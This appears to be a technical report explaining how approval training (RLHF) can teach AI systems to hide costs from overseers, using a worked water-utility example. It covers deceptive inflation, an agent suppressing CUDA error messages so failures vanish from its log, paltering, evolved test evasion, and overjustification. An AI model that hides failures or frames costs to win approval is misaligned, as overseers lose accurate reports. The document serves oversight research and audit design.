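# Unmodeled costs and learned concealment in AI proposals: telling them apart and choosing remedies

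## Two ways the costs of an AI's proposal go unseen

Organizations ask AI systems for plans, such as a maintenance schedule, a change to a company's software, or a way to spend a budget. Usually the system does not carry out its own plan. It makes a *proposal*, which is an option together with a description of it, and an *overseer* decides whether to go ahead. The overseer is a person or committee, together with any tools they use to reach a judgment, including other AI systems.

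Sometimes the overseer approves a proposal and a serious cost comes to light months later. The simpler explanation is an *unmodeled cost*, a harmful side effect that neither the overseer nor the AI system had represented when the system made the proposal. Such costs can arise without anyone doing anything wrong, and engineers and planners ran into them long before AI systems existed.

The other explanation is how developers train these systems. Most AI assistants go through some form of *approval training*, in which the system produces several outputs, people rate or compare them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what people rated highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because human ratings are slow and expensive, developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them and use its predictions for much of the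 process. If overseers approve more readily when they fail to notice a cost, approval training can produce *learned concealment*, a tendency to choose options whose costs are hard to notice or to describe options so that overseers miss the costs. A system can have this tendency without any plan to deceive, and sometimes without any information about the cost.

### One decision, two possible histories

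In an invented example, a water utility asks an AI system for ways to cut corrosion in its pipes. All values are in millions of dollars a year. Option A, relining the worst mains, saves 10 in leaks and repairs and costs 4, mostly for digging up streets. Its description lists that cost. Option B, a chemical additive, also saves 10, but it ends up in the wastewater, and the sewage works will have to spend 6 to remove it. B's description does not list this cost. The reviewer suspects from experience that every plan costs something, so they allow 3 for whatever may be missing.

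| | Benefit | True cost | Cost the reviewer counts | Judged value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 4 (listed) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 10 | 6 (unlisted) | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The reviewer picks B. The utility expects to be better off by 1 than with A, but ends up worse off by 2. *Overestimation*, the amount by which the overseer's assessment exceeds the true value, is 0 for A and 3 for B.

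If an option has benefit *b* and true cost *c*, and the reviewer counts a cost of *k*, the reviewer judges its value to be *b* − *k*. Its true value is *b* − *c*, so the reviewer overestimates it by *c* − *k*. Both options have the same benefit, so the reviewer chooses B whenever they count its cost as less than 4. A reviewer who counted 5 would still have overestimated B's value by 1, but would have correctly chosen A.

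This arithmetic is the same whether or not the system knew of the cost. Here, knowing of a cost means only carrying information about it that the system could report or that shapes its output. In one case, the system had no information about the cost to the sewage works, because nobody had given it the discharge data and its general knowledge of water chemistry was not enough to infer the cost. In the other, the discharge data was in the files the system read, but it left the cost out because descriptions without such costs had received better ratings over thousands of earlier proposals. In both cases, the reviewer reads the same page, allows the same 3, and approves the same option at a judged value of 7.

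A reviewer therefore cannot determine the cause from a single decision. The decision can at most shift the odds, to the extent that a concealing system produces proposals like B more often than an ignorant one does. If the rate were three in ten for the concealing system and one in ten for the ignorant one, one such proposal would triple the odds of concealment. But estimating those rates requires many proposals, and a reviewer who has only the corrosion decision cannot do it.

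### What repeated training changes

Suppose the utility makes requests like this every month. If some costs go unmodeled and nothing in the system responds to approval, how often hidden costs turn up will depend on the water engineering, and won't increase because reviewers keep saying yes. Once the utility learns about the sewage works, it can prevent that particular error by adding a line for wastewater to its standard form.

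Approval training affects both which plan the system proposes and how it describes that plan. With the ratings above, the training algorithm receives 7 for B and 6 for A, so it adjusts the system toward B and similar plans. The incentive to leave costs out of the description is stronger. If the description of B included the sewage works, the reviewer would rate B 4 instead of 7. Omitting the sewage works therefore gains 3 points of approval without any change to the plan, while choosing B over A gains only 1.

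The new line on the form removes the reward for leaving out wastewater, but the system is still rewarded for leaving out any cost the form does not cover. With continued training, it may drift toward plans that wear out customers' boilers or push expenses into a year the form does not include. A utility that adds a line each time it discovers another omitted cost could end up adding lines indefinitely.

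The two problems need different remedies. If the system did not model a cost, the utility needs new information from discharge tests, outside experts, or a better simulation. Asking the system to disclose more will accomplish little. If the system modeled the cost but concealed it, the information already exists, and getting the system to reveal it may be cheaper than any study. A study would still find the sewage problem, but it would not change the training that produced the omission.

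### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, drew a closely related distinction in a thought experiment with much higher stakes. A superintelligent AI with hostile aims can only design possible future worlds and show them to people for inspection. If the inspectors approve a world, it comes about. They can apply their values, ask follow-up questions and use every check they can devise, but all of this is far simpler than a whole world. The AI can therefore design what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, which passes inspection but is full of suffering in the parts that the inspection does not reach.

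Armstrong then argues that siren worlds do not need a designer. If they are possible, an unrestricted search through possible worlds will come across them, whoever runs the search and for whatever reason. He grants that good worlds may be more common among those that pass, since a world with hidden horrors also needs machinery to hide them. He then turns to what he calls a *marketing world*, which wins the search by seeming better than every other candidate and need not conceal any evil. A world that really is good will seldom win this way, because its inhabitants do not spend their days proving to an observer that they are happy.

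Armstrong illustrates this with two superintelligences competing for the higher score on some observable scale. One looks after independent people who are in fact happy. The other controls human-like puppets and can score higher on any such scale, because it can make them do anything and appear to feel anything. Adding checks does not remove the difficulty. If the inspectors use a summary, then an automated test, then a brief look by a person, the search will favor whatever passes all three.

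In the history where nobody knew about the sewage works, Option B is a very small-scale marketing world, because it won by seeming better than it was. Learned concealment doesn't exactly fit either of Armstrong's terms. It has no hostile designer, but the selection doesn't start afresh with every request either, because training has already searched at length for what reviewers like and stored the results in the system.

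That last point bears on Armstrong's suggestion to keep searches small. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions produce 2²⁵ possible futures, or about 33.6 million, and Armstrong thinks that so few are unlikely to include a marketing world. But he considers it crucial that, if the decisions are about which AIs to switch on, none of those AIs is itself optimizing for the inspectors' approval. Similarly, if approval training shaped the system that wrote both of the options before the reviewer at the utility, the effective search was as large as the training, even though the reviewer might feel safe comparing only two.

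Armstrong's essay *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* also considers how far honesty could help, in this case with worlds that are terrible by human standards but too complex for anyone to explain why. He argues that a trustworthy AI could always give at least a summary. A world can violate human values only if some procedure leads from human beings to those values, so the AI could name the value and point to the part of the procedure that yields it, even if we could not understand the details. One commenter drew an analogy to Gödel's theorem, suggesting that there may be bad worlds that no explanation can capture, just as there are true mathematical statements that a given formal system cannot prove. This may be a real worry for whole worlds, but it has little force for the costs of a corrosion plan, because a sentence and a number are enough to convey the bill at the sewage works.

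The argument depends on the AI having the information. An honest system that never modeled the sewage works can't include them in its summary, so honesty is a remedy only for costs the system has modeled. Armstrong is also very skeptical that anyone will obtain an AI as trustworthy as the argument requires.

### Dai's question and Christiano's answer

People often approve plans with unforeseen consequences, including their own. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, asked Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, why this should be worse when an AI system proposes the plan. They were discussing *informed oversight*, Christiano's term for the problem of giving an overseer enough insight to judge what an AI system does. Dai suggested that the overseer could rate each action as if the idea had been their own. The overseer would miss some bad consequences, but would also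 miss them if they made the decisions themselves.

Christiano disagreed. People who arrive at a sophisticated plan themselves generally understand why it works, so their reasons for choosing it are also the reasons it is good. A system that searches for approval chooses a plan because it expects the plan to be approved. In Christiano's example, the owner of a computer network wants an AI to protect it from attack, and rewards the AI when there appears to have been no attack. The AI searches for actions after which it expects the owner to conclude that nothing happened, and disabling the alarms is one of them. Training gives the system a good deal of ability to reason about the world, because reasoning helps it earn reward, and the overseer is not guaranteed to pick up everything the system has learned.

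He allowed two exceptions. People sometimes hit on a great action by luck, and they sometimes find one by running a large search, in which case "really powerful searches are scary for the same reason." An engineer at the utility who tries one additive because its chemistry makes sense knows why she chose it. But if she has a program rank a million recipes and takes the top one, she has no better idea than the reviewer of why that recipe came first, even though a person ordered the search.

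Christiano had also said that an overseer must sometimes expect an action to turn out well simply because similar actions have turned out well before, and that a system that gave up this kind of reasoning would fall behind its competitors. Dai replied that people who reason this way face the same danger when they decide for themselves. Suppose someone has an imperfect detector of network attacks and tries several defenses. One of them happens to make the detector report "no attack" during an attack. It looks like a success, so the person does more of it. This error comes from a flawed measure and a habit of repeating what scored well, with no deceiver or AI involved.

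The rejoinder seems right that there is no sharp line between human and AI proposals. A more useful distinction is between choosing an option for reasons someone understands and choosing it because it has done well on a measure that can fail. Approval training is almost by definition the second kind of choice. Christiano's answer survives only as a claim about degree. A person with a faulty detector may repeat a mistake a few dozen times, while a training run can repeat it over a vast number of examples and build it into a system that many people then use.

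Dai also asked why the overseer could not give a low rating to anything they did not understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are hard to discover, and that a rule against them would give up much of a capable system's value. There is also no clearly defined set of actions whose consequences anyone understands completely. At the utility, a rule that rejected every plan with possible unknown side effects would reject option A as well.

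### Cases in between

In one history of option B, the system knew of the cost and approval training had produced the omission, while in the other neither was true. But either factor can be present without the other, and many real incidents will probably fall between these two cases.

| Case | Did the system know of the cost? | Did approval training make such proposals more common? |
|---|---|---|
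| Plain unmodeled cost | No | No |
| Blind selection | No | No |
| Learned habit without knowledge | No | Yes |
| Rewarded ignorance | No, though it could have found out | Yes |
| Known cost thought unimportant | Yes | No |
| True but misleading description | Usually | Sometimes |
| Learned concealment with knowledge | Yes | Yes |

*Blind selection* means picking the best-looking of many options, which favors those with unseen costs even if nothing in the system tracks such costs. Suppose a program generates 500 additive recipes at random and the utility takes the one with the highest judged value. Only the costs that the reviewer notices lower a recipe's ranking, so the winner is likely to be worse than judged. The expected shortfall can be calculated from the number of options and the size of the reviewer's errors. The generator has not learned to produce recipes with hidden costs, however,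 so its next recipe will be no worse on average than its first.

The clearest illustration of a learned habit without knowledge comes from outside machine learning. *Thoughts on solving deep deception*, an essay on the limits of monitoring AI systems for deceptive reasoning, retells how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated in 2000. After each mutation, his program paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually the organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and resume outside it. When Ofria made the test environment harder to recognize, organisms appeared that sped up at random, so some of them passed the test. He eventually succeeded by watching the organisms in real time and removing any that began to replicate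 faster than their ancestors.

These organisms had no thoughts to inspect. The essay concludes that the deception was a property of the environment and its overseer more than of the organisms. It warns that if developers penalize deceptive reasoning in AI while misled overseers still give good ratings, training may produce behavior that misleads people without any reasoning about how to mislead them. The anecdote is limited evidence about AI systems because it is third-hand and concerns very simple programs, but it does show that selection against a test can produce behavior that defeats the test without any understanding. A comparable system at the utility would have come to favor additives because they got good ratings, and they got good ratings because their costs fell on somebody else's budget. The system would have nothing to report if someone asked it about the sewage works.

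Even so, such a habit must be tied to some cue. One participant in the exchange between Dai and Christiano observed that when training compresses the results of a large search into a system, the system has to learn some facts about the winning action to find it again with little computation. An overseer with access to those facts might recognize the action as bad. The cue "additive, paid for elsewhere" would be useful for the reviewer to see, even though it doesn't amount to knowledge of a cost of 6 at the sewage works.

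*Rewarded ignorance* is hard to classify because it fits both definitions. A system might be able to run a wastewater simulation before it writes its proposal. When the simulation finds a cost, the system includes it in the description and gets a lower rating. After enough training, the system stops running the simulation. Neither the system nor the reviewer has then represented the cost at the time of the proposal, so the cost counts as unmodeled. But approval training has also produced a tendency to choose options with hard-to-notice costs, so this is learned concealment too. The second description matters more for choosing a remedy, because even if the utility supplies the missing information once, the training will keep discouraging the system from looking.

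The closest measurement comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used small language models as assistants in a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, and the researchers controlled whether the assistant could see that the cheapest item had the feature, could see that it lacked the feature, or had no information either way. When the assistant had no information, it claimed the feature was present in 20.9% of cases before it was trained on customer satisfaction and in 84.5% afterward. When it could see that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

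Training in this experiment weakened the link between what the assistant could see and what it claimed. The researchers fixed what it could see, so training did not make it ignorant. A measure of the association, on which 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. When information has so little effect on the output, training does little to reward gathering it. The models were small even for 2025, and the shop was a simulation with one narrow kind of reward, so the percentages should not be applied to other systems, but the direction of the change is relevant to the utility.

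With a *known cost thought unimportant*, the system has the discharge data but leaves out the sewage works because it has classed the expense as minor or as another department's business. In a discussion with Christiano, Dai gave a more dramatic example of an AI that, when asked to make money, hacks into a bank without detection because it does not realize that its user would object. Christiano regarded this as a failure of competence, and said it would be worse if the AI hacked undetectably because it knew that detection would bring correction. Only the worse case depends on what the overseer might notice. A reviewer can therefore distinguish an error of judgment at the utility from learned concealment by asking whether the system would have left out an equally large cost that the reviewer was certain to spot. If it would, the omission probably reflects poor judgment about importance, and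 telling the system which costs count may be enough to correct it.

The hardest case to classify is a description that misleads even though every sentence in it is true. It can do this through *framing*, the choice of what to include, omit and stress. For example, the description of option B might instead mention the sewage works in its last line, as "a modest additional load at the treatment plant." The description would then include the cost, but the reviewer might still allow only 3.

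Language models readily produce descriptions of this kind. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 invented scenarios, asking them to summarize three favorable and three adverse facts for someone facing a decision. Each scenario had two versions, one with neutral instructions and one with a role and an institutional goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The goal had almost no effect on which facts appeared. The models included 99.6% of the adverse facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% with a goal. *JANUS* also compared how much space each side received, which facts came first, whether exact numbers were kept, and how the text characterized each fact. A single added word can change the characterization, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900."

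The order of facts and the wording used to characterize them changed the most. When models had a goal, the share of pairs in which the favorable fact came before the adverse one rose by about 11 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 configurations. All 12 shifted toward wording that suited the goal. Neither larger models nor versions that reason step by step before answering were reliably more neutral. For most models, there was almost no distortion in legal scenarios, while media, workplace and finance scenarios had the most. Nearly all of these summaries would have passed a check for whether each material fact was present. A small language model matched the text to the facts and scored the wording. Human audits agreed closely with its matching and somewhat less closely with its scoring, so the figures for wording are less reliable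 than those for inclusion and order.

Giannouris and colleagues supplied the goal in the instructions, so their results show how easily a model tilts a true description, not that approval training taught it to. The shop experiment by Liang and colleagues tests the effect of training more directly. They found that paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, became much more frequent after training on customer satisfaction. It also became more damaging, with the associated loss on their measure of how well the customer's purchase turned out rising from 0.49 to 0.89. The loss after training was larger than for any other misleading habit they measured, including claims made without evidence.

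## Checking whether the approval signal rewards hidden costs

Before it looks at any AI system, a utility can check whether its approval process gives a proposal a higher rating when a cost is left out. If it does, training on those ratings pushes a system toward proposals with hidden costs. Finding out whether a particular system has responded to that pressure takes evidence about the system itself.

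### How large an allowance is large enough

In the corrosion example, option B gets the higher rating whenever *k*, the reviewer's allowance for unlisted costs, is below A's listed cost of 4. This threshold doesn't depend on B's true cost, so B would still win by the same margin if the sewage works had to spend 60 instead of 6.

If B is the only plan available, leaving the sewage works out of the description results in a rating of 10 − *k* instead of 4, so the omission raises the rating whenever *k* is below 6.

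| Allowance | Rating of A | Rating of B, cost listed | Rating of B, cost omitted | Gain from omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A reviewer who allows 5 picks A over B. But in any month when the system has nothing better than B to propose, even this reviewer gives an extra point for leaving out the sewage works.

### True return and inferred return

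*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the general case in RLHF. Let *s* be the full sequence of events while a system works, including the commands it runs and their effects on the world. The *true return* *G*(*s*) is the value the overseer would give *s* if they saw all of it. A *policy* is a system's rule for choosing actions, and *J* is the average true return over the sequences that a policy produces.

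The overseer sees only an *observation* *O*(*s*), and different sequences can lead to the same one. A harmless additive and an additive that fouls the wastewater can both produce the same one-page summary. From the observation the overseer forms a *belief*, which assigns a probability *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) to each sequence *s*′ that might lie behind it. The overseer's judgment is the average of the true returns, weighted by this belief:

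*Ĝ*(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) · *G*(*s*′)

The sum runs over all possible sequences *s*′, and *Ĝ* is the *inferred return*. The reviewer's allowance of 3 is an average of this kind if they think a plan with no listed cost is equally likely to cost 0 or 6.

During training, the overseer compares pairs of observations. They usually prefer the one with the higher inferred return, *Ĝ*, and make more mistakes when the two returns are close. The training algorithm treats these choices as if the overseer had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it can work out the differences in *Ĝ*, but it treats them as differences in *G*. The system therefore learns to maximize *Ĵ*, the average inferred return, instead of *J*, as the overseer wanted.

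### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues divide the overseer's error on a sequence into an overestimation error, max(*Ĝ* − *G*, 0), and an underestimation error, max(*G* − *Ĝ*, 0). They average each error over the sequences a policy produces and compare the averages with those of a reference policy.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average inferred return are both higher than those of the reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower. An overjustifying system gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it going through last week's work in detail, which keeps the adviser better informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

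The paper's main result, Theorem 4.5, applies when the same events always produce the same observation. A policy is "best" if it has the highest possible true return, and "best-looking" if it has the highest possible inferred return. If the best policy is not best-looking and the best-looking policy is not best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one.

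The proof starts with a single sequence, where the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals *Ĝ* − *G* because at least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaged over a policy's sequences, this difference equals *Ĵ* − *J*. The best-looking policy has a higher *Ĵ* and a lower *J* than the best policy, so its average difference is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation on average, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher *Ĵ* is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower *J* is overjustification.

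*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluation overestimates it, relative to the best policy, by at least the true value it loses. In the corrosion example, the reviewer overestimates B by 3 and A by 0, and choosing B loses 2, so the reviewer prefers B by 1.

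The overseer in this model is idealized, since people do not hold probabilities over whole sequences of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. But the last step of the proof works for any *Ĝ*, however the overseer arrives at it. That step depends more heavily on training having found a policy that maximizes *Ĵ*, which would take unlimited comparisons and a perfect search. Real training stops short of that, and the theorem does not give the size of the resulting loss.

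The theorem also doesn't identify the cause. The proof compares a policy that looks better with one that is better, regardless of how either arose. If a utility takes the top-rated of 500 random recipes, selection alone can produce deceptive inflation, with no learned tendency in the generator. Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" to mean the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it is intended.

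A single overestimated plan may also have been the right choice. If option A had cost 7 instead of 4, its true value would have been 3, and B would have been the better plan at 4, even though the reviewer overestimated it at 7. Lang and colleagues construct small cases of every combination, including a poor choice that is better than it looks.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

Their main example is an AI agent that installs two pieces of software, a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, which lets other programs use the card for computation. The overseer reads only a log. The agent can add a standard suffix to the CUDA command that discards error messages. A successful installation still appears in the log, but a failed one does not.

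The driver is worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A failure that shows in the log subtracts 5, and one that the agent hides subtracts 5 + *r*, where *r* is how much the overseer minds the hiding. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there, for a total of 1, or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −4 − *r*. Let *h* be the probability that the overseer gives to the hidden failure when they see such a log.

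The overseer then judges the silent log at 1 − *h*(5 + *r*), and a log with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. Success is worth 11 whether or not the agent used the suffix, so only failures matter for the comparison. Hiding them pays whenever *h*(5 + *r*) is less than 5, which means

*h* < 5 / (5 + *r*).

The left side of the earlier comparison, *h*(5 + *r*), is the overseer's allowance for silence, and 5 is the cost that an honest log would show. The corrosion example has the same structure. If *r* is 1, honest logging earns more approval than hiding only when the overseer thinks hiding is more than 83% likely. If the overseer thinks it is only 10% likely, they would have to regard a hidden failure as more than ten times as bad as a visible one.

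The table gives the values for two cases, both with *r* = 1. In the first, CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and the overseer's suspicion is 50%. In the second, these figures are 10% and 90%.

| After installing the driver | True value, first case | Judged value, first case | True value, second case | Judged value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
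| Try CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training leads the agent to discard errors. The overseer overestimates that policy by 1.5 on average and the honest policy by 0, so this is deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by fitting a reward model to a simulated overseer's choices and computing the best policy under it. With an even chance of success, the best policy switched from discarding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. No person or language model took part, so the result confirms the arithmetic but does not show how suspicious real reviewers are.

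### What suspicion costs

In the second case the overseer is very suspicious, so the agent no longer gains by hiding failures. CUDA now has only a one in ten chance of installing, and an attempt is worth making only if the chance is above one in three, so the agent should stop after the driver. But stopping leaves nothing about CUDA in the log, which the overseer reads as a probable hidden failure and judges at −4.4. The policy that looks best to the overseer is to attempt the installation with full logging, which is worth −2.5. The agent wastes effort to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification, and the overseer ends up 3.5 worse off than if the agent had stopped.

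Changing the overseer's level of suspicion, *h*, cannot make stopping the best-looking choice as long as CUDA has any chance of installing. An agent that stops always leaves the silent log, while an agent that tries CUDA and discards errors leaves either the same silent log or a visible success. The second policy therefore looks better at every value of *h*.

In a companion example, by contrast, a silent log can mean success. The agent is meant to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, an add-on for numerical work whose default log records only errors. If the overseer is 90% confident that a silent log means NumPy is installed, the policy that looks best to the overseer is to stop after Python and take credit for both. If the overseer is only 10% confident, the policy that looks best is to produce a long, detailed log that the overseer did not want to read. The right action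 is to install NumPy with the default log, but that doesn't look best at any level of confidence, because stopping after Python produces the same silence without the risk of a visible error.

The corrosion example has this problem too. Suppose option C saves 10 and has no costs. Its description lists no cost, so the reviewer gives it the same rating as B. An allowance below 4 makes the ratings favor B over A, while an allowance above 4 makes them favor A over C, and the utility then gets a plan worth 6 instead of one worth 10. No allowance gets both comparisons right, because the reviewer can't tell B from C. Lang and colleagues also describe a case with three actions in which no pattern of preferences leads training to the best one, again because two different outcomes look identical.

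Lang and colleagues prove that *Ĵ* would equal *J* if the overseer knew the policy exactly, knew how the world responds to it, and reasoned perfectly from what they saw, though they call these conditions unrealistic. The overseer would still misjudge individual sequences, but the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average. Such an overseer could even rate a policy correctly without looking at the log, by working out what the policy would do. If they knew that the agent always discards errors, they would read every silent log as a failure and give the policy in the first case its true rating of 3.

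In practice the policy changes during training, while the overseer's beliefs come from earlier proposals. Suppose half of the plans without a listed cost have turned out to cost nothing and half have cost 6. An allowance of 3 is then right on average, but it rewards leaving out a cost of 6, so the policy begins to omit costs it used to describe honestly. Once nine in ten plans without a listed cost actually cost 6, the correct allowance is 5.4, and an overseer who still uses 3 is too generous by 2.4. Lang and colleagues suggest building the overseer's beliefs into the training, but Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks.

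### Qualities that nobody scores

An approval process can also go wrong without anyone hiding anything. Suppose the utility's form has lines for leaks, expense and disruption to traffic, but none for how easily a crew can repair the pipes in twenty years. A system trained on the resulting ratings will put its effort into the qualities listed on the form. Its description may state openly that the new joints are hard to reach, but the reviewer gives the same rating because the form has no place for that information. This is *neglect*, too little effort on qualities that nobody scores.

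The utility can distinguish neglect from hiding by giving the same proposal to two groups of reviewers and stating the cost prominently for only one group. If that group gives lower ratings, reviewers penalize the cost when they see it, so a system can gain by hiding it. If both groups give the same ratings, better disclosure will not help, and the utility has to change what it scores.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how much damage an AI can do when its score leaves out things people care about. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot, representing any AI agent, keeps changing the world to raise a score that covers only some of the attributes.

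They first prove that if the robot's improvements settle into a final state, every unscored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, and get a better score, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. The score covers only revenue and engagement. The site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, a total of 16. As the AI shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. If the AI continues until it maximizes its score, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1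 each, diversity and well-being fall to 0, and the total drops to about 14.1. An operator who checked halfway would have concluded that the score was working well.

The minimum may be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give exact conditions for unlimited harm. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state. Optimization will then eventually exceed any given level of harm, provided some unscored attribute can fall far enough.

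A utility can use the conditions to see how far its ratings could drive down an unscored attribute. If regulations require that a standard crew can reach every joint, for example, ease of repair can fall to that standard but no further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a higher score means real improvement if the robot keeps every unscored attribute at its starting value, though they acknowledge that this is hard without a full list of the attributes.

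### Is neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026) make a stronger claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They argue that any optimized AI agent will neglect what its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method, and that this neglect is structural rather than a bug engineers can fix. They build on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort to those an employer can measure.

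Wang and Huang assume that work has several qualities, that the evaluation covers fewer than all of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. More effort on a quality improves it, with diminishing returns. The overseer gives quality *i* a true weight *w*ᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight *r*ᵢ if it covers it. The agent then acts as if the weight were

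- λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers, and
- (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for a quality that it does not cover.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the overseer's real aims, drives the agent's behavior. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. Their main proposition is that an agent of this kind puts too little effort, or at best the right amount, into the qualities the evaluation doesn't cover, and produces a worse overall result than it could have with the same total effort.

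Suppose corrosion protection and ease of repair are equally important, but the evaluation covers only protection. Let *w* and *r* be 1 and λ be 0.5, let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and let the agent have 100 units of effort. An even split is best, but the agent weights protection at 1 and ease of repair at 0.5, so it spends 80 units on protection and 20 on ease of repair. This lowers the total value by about 5%. If λ is 0.1, the split is about 55 to 45 and the loss is only about 0.1%. Even if some distortion is inevitable, it may be too small to matter.

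Wang and Huang also define a *distortion index* for each quality, the agent's weight divided by the true weight. For an uncovered quality this is 1 − λ. They propose calculating it before deployment to predict which qualities will suffer. For a covered quality, they take an index above 1 to mean too much effort and one below 1 to mean too little. This cut-off is wrong because the agent divides a fixed amount of effort, so only the size of one index relative to the others matters. In the example with λ at 0.5, corrosion protection has an index of exactly 1 and gets 80 units of effort instead of 50. If the reward weight were 0.8, the index would be 0.9, which is supposed to mean too little effort, but protection would still get about 76 units. The index remains helpful for ranking qualities by how badly the evaluation underweights them.

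The claim of inevitability depends on a step that the four assumptions do not justify. Wang and Huang go from an evaluation with fewer numbers than qualities to one that gives some qualities no weight. But a single number can reflect every quality. If the reviewer in the example rated each plan by the sum of corrosion protection and ease of repair, one number would reflect both qualities, and the agent's best split would be 50 and 50.

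They anticipate this kind of objection and reply that a single score loses information and guides the agent in only one direction. But to choose well, an agent needs only a score that ranks the options correctly, not a separate report on each quality.

A correct total is hard to produce because someone has to know about every cost and weigh it properly. The reviewer of the corrosion plan, for example, did not know about the sewage works. Neglect is therefore likely in any complicated task, but it happens because people leave things out, not because evaluations are finite. This is a better situation for the designer of an approval process, since adding a missing quality to the total can remove the distortion caused by omitting it.

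A second proposition concerns agents that use software tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to check and that many pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output is suitable as input for the next. If every pair counts, 10 tools add 55 qualities and 40 tools add 820. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 24% with 40. This is a good reason to review an approval process whenever a system gets new tools.

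Their own model does not support their conclusion that the distortion grows as coverage falls. With 100 equally important qualities, the same numbers as before and λ at 0.5, the loss is 1.2% if the evaluation covers 90 qualities, 5.7% if it covers 33, 3.5% if it covers 10, and 0.5% if it covers one. An evaluation that covers almost nothing distorts very little, because the agent's remaining weights are nearly proportional to the true ones. The most harmful evaluation in this model covers a substantial part of what matters but not all of it, as most approval forms probably do.

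### Questions to ask of an approval process

A reviewer or designer can answer most of these questions from the forms, a sample of past proposals and a few trial ratings.

1. Which costs have no place in the report? It helps to go through everyone who might pay, such as other departments, customers, neighbors and whoever runs the budget in ten years. If a group has no line on the form, a system can shift costs to it without lowering its rating.

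2. What do reviewers take silence to mean? The utility can measure the allowance by giving reviewers several versions of one plan, one with no stated cost and the others with stated costs of different sizes. The stated cost that gets the same rating as silence is the allowance. For option B that would be 3. If honest descriptions usually list more than this, leaving costs out pays.

3. Which different situations look the same on the page? "No cost found" and "nobody looked" often do, as do a free plan and a plan whose costs fall elsewhere. No allowance will suit both. The reviewer needs some evidence that separates them, such as the result of a discharge test, and a box marked "no known costs" will not do if the system can tick it without checking.

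4. Who writes the description, and do the ratings of that description go into training? If the system writes it and they do, omission is the easiest way to gain approval. If someone else writes the section on costs, the system can still gain by choosing plans whose costs that person is likely to miss.

5. Does a stated cost change the rating? The trial with two groups of reviewers answers this. A cost that makes no difference even when everyone can see it is a matter of neglect, and asking for fuller descriptions will not solve it.

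6. What does an honest system have to do to earn a good rating? Long logs that nobody reads and tests with no bearing on the decision are signs of overjustification. So is a pattern of rejecting simple plans because they seem too cheap.

7. When do reviewers fix the rating? If they do so on the day of the decision and never revise it, a bill that arrives at the sewage works six months later has no effect on what the system learns.

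8. Whose approval shaped the system? A utility that never trains on its own ratings may still have bought a system that a developer trained on other people's. The developer's raters then matter as much as the utility's reviewers, and the utility should put the same questions to the developer.

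## Calculating how much selection alone explains

When a reviewer rates many random additive recipes, the top-rated one is usually worth less than its rating because of selection alone, even if the reviewer's ratings are right on average. The same happens when a reviewer picks among proposals from a trained system, so treating a shortfall as a sign of concealment requires knowing how large a shortfall to expect without concealment.

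### The optimizer's curse

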